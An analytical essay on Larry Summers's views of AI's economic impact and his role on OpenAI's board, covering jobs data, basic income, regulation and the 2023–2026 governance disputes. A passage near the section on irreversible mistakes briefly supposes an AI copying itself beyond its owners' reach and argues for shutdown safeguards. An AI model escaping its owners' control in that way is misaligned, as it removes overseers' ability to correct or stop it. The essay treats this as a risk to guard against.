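By August 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction," according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He did expect AI to affect entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had reported an early sign of this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations.

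They compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole firm cannot explain the gap, but a shock to particular occupations could. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The finding is consistent with AI replacing junior workers, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

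The causal evidence is better for call centers, though it concerns productivity, not jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. At that rate, the company would need about 13 percent fewer agents to handle the same number of problems, though that number could change with demand.

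### When cheaper work means more jobs

Suppose 100 people review 1,000 contracts a month at $100 each. AI then lets each person review twice as many, and competition halves the price. The number of jobs then depends on the elasticity of demand:

| Elasticity of demand | Reviews bought | Total spending | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | $70,700 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $100,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $200,000 | 200 |

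If the elasticity is below one, customers buy more reviews but not twice as many, so some reviewers lose their jobs. If it is above one, customers buy more than twice as many and the firms have to hire, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

Summers expected some sectors to gain jobs this way and others to lose them. His distrust of confident long-run forecasts is sensible because the elasticity of demand can change as a market grows. The economist James Bessen found that employment in American cotton textiles rose for decades while machines made cloth cheaper, because people had owned few clothes and wanted more. Once they had enough, further gains in productivity reduced employment. A forecaster who measured the elasticity correctly in 1850 could still have been wrong about employment in 1950. The same caution applies to the nearly unlimited demand for analysis in Summers's own study.

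The table also assumes that every review still needs a person. If AI does the whole job, reviewers get no work whether customers buy 4,000 reviews or 4 million. Elastic demand can therefore protect jobs while AI helps people work, but not if AI replaces almost all forms of labor.

### Taxes and social insurance

Summers wants a larger state. In September 2025 he said the federal government mainly looks after the old, provides services whose relative price has risen, redistributes income, pays interest and defends the country. He thought all five would need a larger share of GDP just to work as well as they did in 1990. Drawing on work with Natasha Sarin, a Yale law professor and former Treasury official, he estimated the increase at about 5 percent of GDP, though he warned against giving the number much weight. Five percent of GDP was about $1.5 trillion in 2025.

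Summers would first tax those most able to pay. But he noted that European social democracies have less progressive tax systems than the United States, and he expected to see very broad taxes that pay for more social insurance. The case for broad taxes hardly depends on AI, since the government needs revenue anyway to support an aging population and pay interest on its debt. AI would affect which broad tax to choose, because a payroll tax raises less if income shifts from workers to owners, while owners also pay a consumption tax when they spend.

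He also favored more place-based aid, which directs help to struggling regions. Austin, Glaeser and Summers had argued in *Jobs for the Heartland* (2018) that subsidizing employment does more good where many people are out of work. If AI does displace the cognitive class, the first job losses could be in Manhattan and San Francisco, and a program designed for former factory towns would miss them.

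### Why he doubts a basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) would pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. Summers was unconvinced, for two reasons. The first is that he doesn't think comfort makes people happy if they have no vocation. He pointed to how people he knows feel about retirement and to the lives of those who inherit fortunes, though he told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that he had never seen a systematic study of heirs. At CFR he compared a future with AI to Qatar, where natural resources let citizens live well without working. He considered this a problem, though a "high-class" one.

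His second reason is that a universal payment ignores what governments know about who is likely to work. Paying an 86-year-old or a severely disabled person discourages little work, because few of them would work anyway, while paying a healthy 30-year-old may discourage more. Governments can tell these groups apart, so they can give more to the first without much affecting the second. Summers called the universal approach, which both James Tobin and Milton Friedman had supported, "basically terrible economics." A payment of $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly twice Summers's entire expansion of the state. With the same money, the government could pay a tenth of adults $10,000 a month.

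Still, Summers said he was haunted by the thought that he might have had equally clever arguments against Social Security if Franklin Roosevelt had asked him in 1934.

Recent trials of guaranteed income give only modest support to Summers's concerns. The largest American trial, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group and spent more time on leisure. In a smaller German trial that reported in 2025, people who received 1,200 euros a month kept working about 40 hours a week on average and were more satisfied with their lives. Summers said the latest results leaned slightly toward his concerns, but admitted he had not studied them closely. The German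 result weighs against those concerns. Most people in these trials evidently did not give up their vocation because of the money.

The better reply to Summers is that his arguments against a basic income would fail if his own forecast came true. His second argument assumes that most healthy adults can find useful work, so discouraging them from working does harm. If AI replaced almost all labor, that harm would nearly disappear, and age and disability would no longer identify the people who need help. His first argument would also fail, because refusing people an income does not give them a vocation when there are no jobs. No trial has tested a basic income under these conditions, since every recipient lived in an economy full of jobs and knew the payments would end. Targeted insurance makes more sense for the next decade, but a basic income would make more sense in the world Summers thinks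 possible in a generation.

### How much the state should control

Summers joked in September 2025 that his view of planning for AI depended on the day. On Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays he worried that profound change was coming and that nothing guaranteed a good result, and on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays he remembered how much damage confident planners had done. He favored "fast feedback and adaptation" over extensive planning, and rejected anything like the French state planning of the 1960s. In October 2024 he had told Walker that committing to one structure can be very damaging if its direction turns out to be wrong.

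Others wanted more preparation. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, said that institutions "must act now" to steer AI toward complementing people, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The letter was four sentences long, so it is compatible with many policies, including some that Summers supports. He and the signatories differ over timing, but one of his own arguments counts against waiting. At CFR he warned that policies are hard to end because they create groups that depend on them, and cited the century-old Jones Act, which protects American shipping. Technologies create such groups too. If a government waits to see what AI does, companies, investors and users may become too attached to AI's worst uses to let the government act.

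Summers rejected the idea that the government should eventually nationalize AI. He told Walker that computing had become central to defense without being nationalized, and that the United States had reached the Moon with heavy state control but private contractors. He said some parts might belong in public hands, but couldn't name them. He also told the CFR audience that AI "can't be left to the AI geniuses," just as he thought the world would have fared badly if the physicists at Los Alamos had controlled the atomic bomb. But he thought the US government wasn't "remotely set up" for the job. He complained that its antitrust and national security officials who deal with big technology companies had never met to make policy, though he admitted the remark was more colorful than true.

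The nuclear comparison makes his case against nationalization harder to defend. The US government owned the bomb project and tightly controlled nuclear technology afterward. If AI is more like a bomb than a computer, that precedent supports much more state control than he wanted.

He was also skeptical of breaking up large technology companies. Several firms were competing fiercely to build large AI models, and he said that whenever he heard about monopoly, he soon read an article about ruinous overbuilding, as with the railroads. But overbuilding can lead to monopoly. After American railroads built too much track, many went bankrupt, and financiers combined the survivors into a few large systems that the government then had to regulate. Summers was a director of OpenAI, one of the firms competing to build AI models, when he said this.

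### China, secrecy and the case against a halt

Summers thought Americans overestimated China, as they had the Soviet Union around 1960 and Japan around 1990. He said a country is usually headed for trouble when its richest citizens try to move their money out. He opposed copying China's industrial policy but did not claim to have an answer on export controls. Asked at CFR about losing access to Taiwan's chips, he called it a major vulnerability and backed more subsidies for American factories, but added that economies adapt better than people expect. Allied bombing of German ball-bearing plants did remarkably little damage to production, and sanctions hurt Russia less than he had expected. These views suggest some doubt about export controls, since China could similarly adapt to a shortage of American chips.

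Summers told Walker that security against espionage was overwhelmingly important, but that some secrecy would slow America's own progress. He said Americans in the 1800s could get blueprints of British textile factories, but a blueprint was not enough to make a factory work. The example fits AI poorly because a trained model is a file, and a thief with enough chips can run it without knowing how to build another. Earlier in the same interview, Summers had used the textile factories to make nearly the opposite point, that with AI "what's known anywhere is likely to be known everywhere."

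He also opposed halting AI development. According to Brookings, an open letter in March 2023 had asked AI labs to pause giant experiments, and two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Summers told Mounk that if the most responsible developers stopped, "others will not fear to tread," and he wanted American institutions to keep the lead. In June 2024 he argued again that a halt would leave the field to adversaries.

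That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a halt that rivals also join and can verify. The argument also assumes that the leader is safer. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who'll win AI race?* that Furman thinks being first will matter only in some areas, while AI going rogue would be a shared problem. If an American company lost control of its own system, leading the race would be no protection.

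### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Summers has said little in public about losing control of AI. At CFR he said he worried about, among other things, misuse by "the wrong people" and fakes that undermine public discussion. He gave his fullest answer on catastrophe when Mounk asked him about AI going rogue. Summers denied being complacent and said people should use as much imagination as possible to contain the risks, but he thought despair was a mistake. In 1945, he said, almost nobody would have expected the world to go more than 70 years without another nuclear attack.

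Mounk replied that humanity has to avoid nuclear war for the next 2,000 years too, and would have to contain a dangerous AI for just as long. The arithmetic supports his point. If the chance of disaster were 1 percent each year, the world would still have a 46 percent chance of getting through 78 years without one, so we can't infer much from its record so far about whether the risk is that high. Its chance of getting through 500 years would be under 1 percent.

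The same problem limits fast feedback. Learning from mistakes works when people notice a mistake, survive it and can correct it before it spreads. A badly designed retraining program meets those conditions, but an AI that copies itself beyond its owners' reach or helps someone release a deadly virus might not. If AI improves itself, as Summers believes it may, people would have less time to react. He fairly warns that planners can go catastrophically wrong, but governments can require safety tests and a reliable way to shut a system down without planning the whole economy. Discussing China, he said prudent policy includes "planning for being wrong," which for AI means putting some safeguards in place before the feedback arrives.

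## What Summers did and defended as an OpenAI director

OpenAI had built one such safeguard into its structure. Its founders registered it as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing. As Lawfare explained, the subsidiary had a legal duty to uphold the nonprofit's mission of building AGI that benefits everyone, and it could pay investors only limited returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could fire the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, board members Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, Georgetown researcher Helen Toner and entrepreneur Tasha McCauley dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

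### How Summers joined the board

Altman returned as chief executive but lost his seat on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, Summers joined, and D'Angelo stayed. Under the deal, these three would appoint up to six more directors and commission an independent investigation of the firing, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*.

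On November 21, 2023, Altman discussed candidates by text with executives at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, according to GeekWire's report on an unredacted version of the thread from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors. That evening Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers smart "but so mercurial. I think it's too risky a proposition." Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the situation, and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this." Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

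Fortune (2023) described the result as a "more favorable board" for Altman. The messages suggest that Altman accepted Summers as a compromise rather than picking him as an ally. Still, Altman had talked with Summers before agreeing to him, and within three weeks Summers was overseeing an inquiry into Altman's conduct. Taylor was in the same position. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions.

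Lopez, in *Economist Larry Summers joins the board of OpenAI*, cited Summers's leadership experience in government, at Harvard and on corporate boards. OpenAI needed some of that experience, because the old directors had failed to explain the firing to employees and investors, and the company was about to deal with governments everywhere. Nadella testified that he wanted a board mature enough to make sure "OpenAI doesn't blow up," and that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

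Critics blamed Summers for helping to cause the 2008 financial crisis. Nomi Prins, an economist and journalist, ranked him first among those responsible because he had opposed stricter regulation of derivatives, according to Common Dreams. That ranking seems harsh, given what the banks did, but the complaint is the most relevant one to his role at OpenAI. In the late 1990s Brooksley Born, who led the agency that oversaw futures trading, wanted to examine the derivatives market, which was new and complicated but which its participants considered safe. Summers, then at the Treasury, opposed her. A director of an AI company has to make similar judgments about products that insiders understand better than he does.

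Prins also cited a 2005 speech in which Summers, then president of Harvard, suggested that differences in aptitude at the highest levels might help explain why few women held top posts in science. He later apologized. The speech was awkward for OpenAI because Toner and McCauley had been the only women on its board, and the three initial directors were all men.

A third complaint was that he knew little about AI beyond its effects on jobs. Summers was open about this, telling Walker that he had been reading blogs, watching YouTube tutorials and talking with OpenAI's staff. When Altman asked whether he wanted to learn to program the models, he said he was too old. He spent about a day a week on OpenAI, divided between learning the technology and governance. Although that is a lot of time for an outside director, it gives a beginner little chance to learn enough to challenge the company's engineers.

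### The WilmerHale review

Summers and Taylor formed the special committee that oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale. Taylor named Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin as the lawyers in charge on December 8, 2023, in an update to the messages he and Altman had sent to staff. Before there were any findings, Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at another firm, said the probe "feels more like a showpiece" to reassure investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields.

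WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary with these findings:

- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the firing.
- The old board's public statement, including the phrase about candor, accurately gave its decision and reasons.
- The directors thought firing him would ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.
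- Concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners did not cause the decision.
- The directors acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
- They had the discretion to fire him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal."

The last finding is weaker than an acquittal. A board often has good enough reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. By this standard, the old board was entitled to fire Altman and the new one to keep him. One could argue that proven lies to the board about something important would have mandated removal, so the lawyers presumably found none. But OpenAI's summary doesn't say what would have mandated removal or, as Fortune (2024) noted, what caused the "loss of trust".

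In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, they reported that the investigation had never produced a written report. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their description of memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations."

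A written report carries ordinary legal risk because an opponent in court may try to obtain it, and Musk had first sued OpenAI eight days before the review's results came out. But a board that has just removed most of its members over a question of trust needs a record that later directors can check. OpenAI's summary mentions WilmerHale briefing only the special committee, which then made a recommendation to the full board. Anyone who wasn't at those briefings depended heavily on what Summers and Taylor had understood and passed on. The two men could have asked for a written version to show other directors in confidence.

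Meanwhile, in March 2024, the board brought Altman back as a director and added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the 2023 messages. The lawyer Nicole Seligman and Instacart's chief executive, Fidji Simo, joined at the same time. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, followed later that year, and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025. The board also set up a mission and strategy committee and a whistleblower hotline, and strengthened its rules on conflicts of interest. It later added a safety and security committee, which Kolter came to lead.

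### The exchange in The Economist

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they stood by firing Altman. Citing senior leaders at the company, they accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and resisting the board's oversight, The Decoder reported. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they thought his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself, and they called for outside regulation.

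Taylor and Summers replied four days later. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation but rejected the account of events at OpenAI. They pointed out that the old board had asked them to serve and that their first step had been to commission an outside review. They quoted the review's finding that concerns about safety, finances or statements to outsiders had not caused Altman's firing. In six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they added, they had found him "highly forthcoming," a phrase quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They regretted that Toner kept revisiting issues the review had examined.

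The finding they quoted is a good answer to the rumor, common in late 2023, that the board had fired Altman over some dangerous discovery, but it does not answer a charge that he was dishonest with the directors. It lists investors, customers and business partners as people Altman had not misled, or at least had not been fired for misleading, but leaves out the board. The next sentence of OpenAI's summary attributes the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, which is close to what Toner and McCauley were saying.

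Safety and honesty are also hard to separate neatly, because directors learn whether a product is safe largely from what the chief executive tells them. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert called by Musk's side, said a board cannot accept such conduct. He was assuming the facts, not testifying that they were true. If they were, the directors would have had a complaint about both honesty and safety, even if they described it only as a loss of trust.

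The testimonial from Summers and Taylor is also weak evidence. Altman had just lost his job over questions about his candor, so he had every reason to be careful with the directors who replaced his accusers. His behavior toward them was relevant to whether he should stay, but it told them little about how he had treated Toner and McCauley. Their reply is also incomplete on ChatGPT. Toner had said on a podcast that week that the old board learned of the chatbot's release from Twitter. Taylor and Summers answered that OpenAI had launched it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That may explain why nobody thought to tell the directors, but it does not dispute Toner's claim that they weren't told.

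Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes OpenAI, wrote in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that he was "not so sure" the reply was in good faith. The reply can be explained without bad faith, since Summers and Taylor had recommended keeping Altman and were defending their own judgment as well as Altman's.

Later testimony has supported Toner and McCauley's general charge. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati had never sat on the board, so she had no vote to justify. This testimony doesn't settle whether firing Altman was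 wise, and the old board's failure to hear his side still looks like a serious mistake.

### His case for a public benefit corporation

By October 2024 OpenAI was considering turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Walker asked Summers how the change would affect OpenAI's incentives. Summers said a public benefit corporation "can have all the incentives to responsible stewardship" found in a nonprofit. In support, he said that nonprofits can be just as commercial, that the law limits their control of for-profit businesses, and that OpenAI needed a structure that could credibly raise capital.

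His example for the first reason was hospitals, where he thought insiders' commercial interests could dominate a nonprofit. There is good evidence for this. The economist Mark Duggan studied a California program that paid hospitals more for treating poor patients, and found that private nonprofits sought the extra money much as for-profit hospitals did. But Jill Horwitz, a law professor, found that nonprofit hospitals were less likely than for-profit ones to concentrate on profitable services, though more likely than government ones.

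OpenAI might be a better example for Summers than any hospital. Its nonprofit board once fired the chief executive, and employees and investors with a financial interest in the company got the decision reversed within a week. But these examples show only that nonprofit status is not enough to keep an organization responsible, not that a public benefit corporation would do equally well. Giving shareholders a larger claim on the profits also adds to the pressure Summers was describing.

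Much of his argument also depends on the word "can." Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of others the company affects. Courts give them wide latitude in how they do this, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it. This lets a conscientious board put safety first, but a board that puts profit first will usually not lose in court. Lawfare argued that self-regulation needs a body able to override the chief executive, but added that OpenAI's experience showed even this might not be enough. It also gave the example of Anthropic, another public benefit corporation, which has a separate trust whose members have no financial interest in the company.

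Summers's second reason is the weakest. He did not name the law he had in mind. US tax rules limit how much of a business a private foundation can own, but they generally exempt public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit had already controlled a for-profit for five years.

OpenAI wanted to change its structure because it needed more capital. Microsoft had invested $13 billion under the old structure, but OpenAI's ambitions were quickly outgrowing that sum, and investors would pay more for a share of unlimited profits. By May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion. Whether it would behave as responsibly after the change depends on who controls it, and Summers did not tell Walker who that should be.

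The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there, did care about control. OpenAI had at first planned to let the nonprofit give it up, but reversed course in May 2025 after talks with both. In October 2025, while Summers was still a director, they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
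- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model.

The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares. These terms make the new structure considerably safer than a public benefit corporation without them, which suggests that the regulators did not think the legal form alone would protect the mission. But the terms only work if people are willing to enforce them. Taylor chairs both boards, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves.

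### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, wanted the court to undo the 2025 conversion and remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury sided with OpenAI after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, as the Associated Press' *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reported.

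Musk lost because he had sued too late. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The latest cutoff date for the three counts, as given by The American Bazaar, was in August 2022, more than a year before Summers joined the board. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether the restructuring he defended was justified. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

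An earlier ruling in the case gives Summers's argument some support, because it means a nonprofit's duties are hard to enforce too. Musk had also tried to sue on behalf of the nonprofit, and the court dismissed those claims because he lacked standing, according to a filing by OpenAI (2026). If even a co-founder and major donor cannot sue in the nonprofit's name, members of the public have little chance of doing so. In practice the public depends on two state attorneys general, whose offices have many other responsibilities.

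### Outside interests and departure

Summers argued for the new structure while he was a director of OpenAI, which wanted it. Walker introduced him as a director, so listeners could take that into account. According to OpenAI's description of its structure in 2023, independent directors held no equity, which would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest. But a director without shares still owes the organization loyalty and confidentiality. When Walker asked which tutorials had helped him, Summers declined to name them because he couldn't remember which were proprietary.

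He had other roles that touched on the subject. When he joined OpenAI's board, he was a director of the payments company Block and the software company Skillsoft, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had named him an adviser in 2011, according to The Hill's *Larry Summers pulled into OpenAI drama as new board member*. Bloomberg Television paid him as a contributor. The network had good reason to mention his OpenAI seat whenever AI came up, because questions about the economy in 2025 were often about an investment boom in which OpenAI was a leading participant.

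On November 17, 2025, Summers withdrew from public commitments after a congressional committee released his emails with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Fortune (2025) reported that he resigned from OpenAI's board two days later. GeekWire's May 2026 list of the foundation's directors did not include him.
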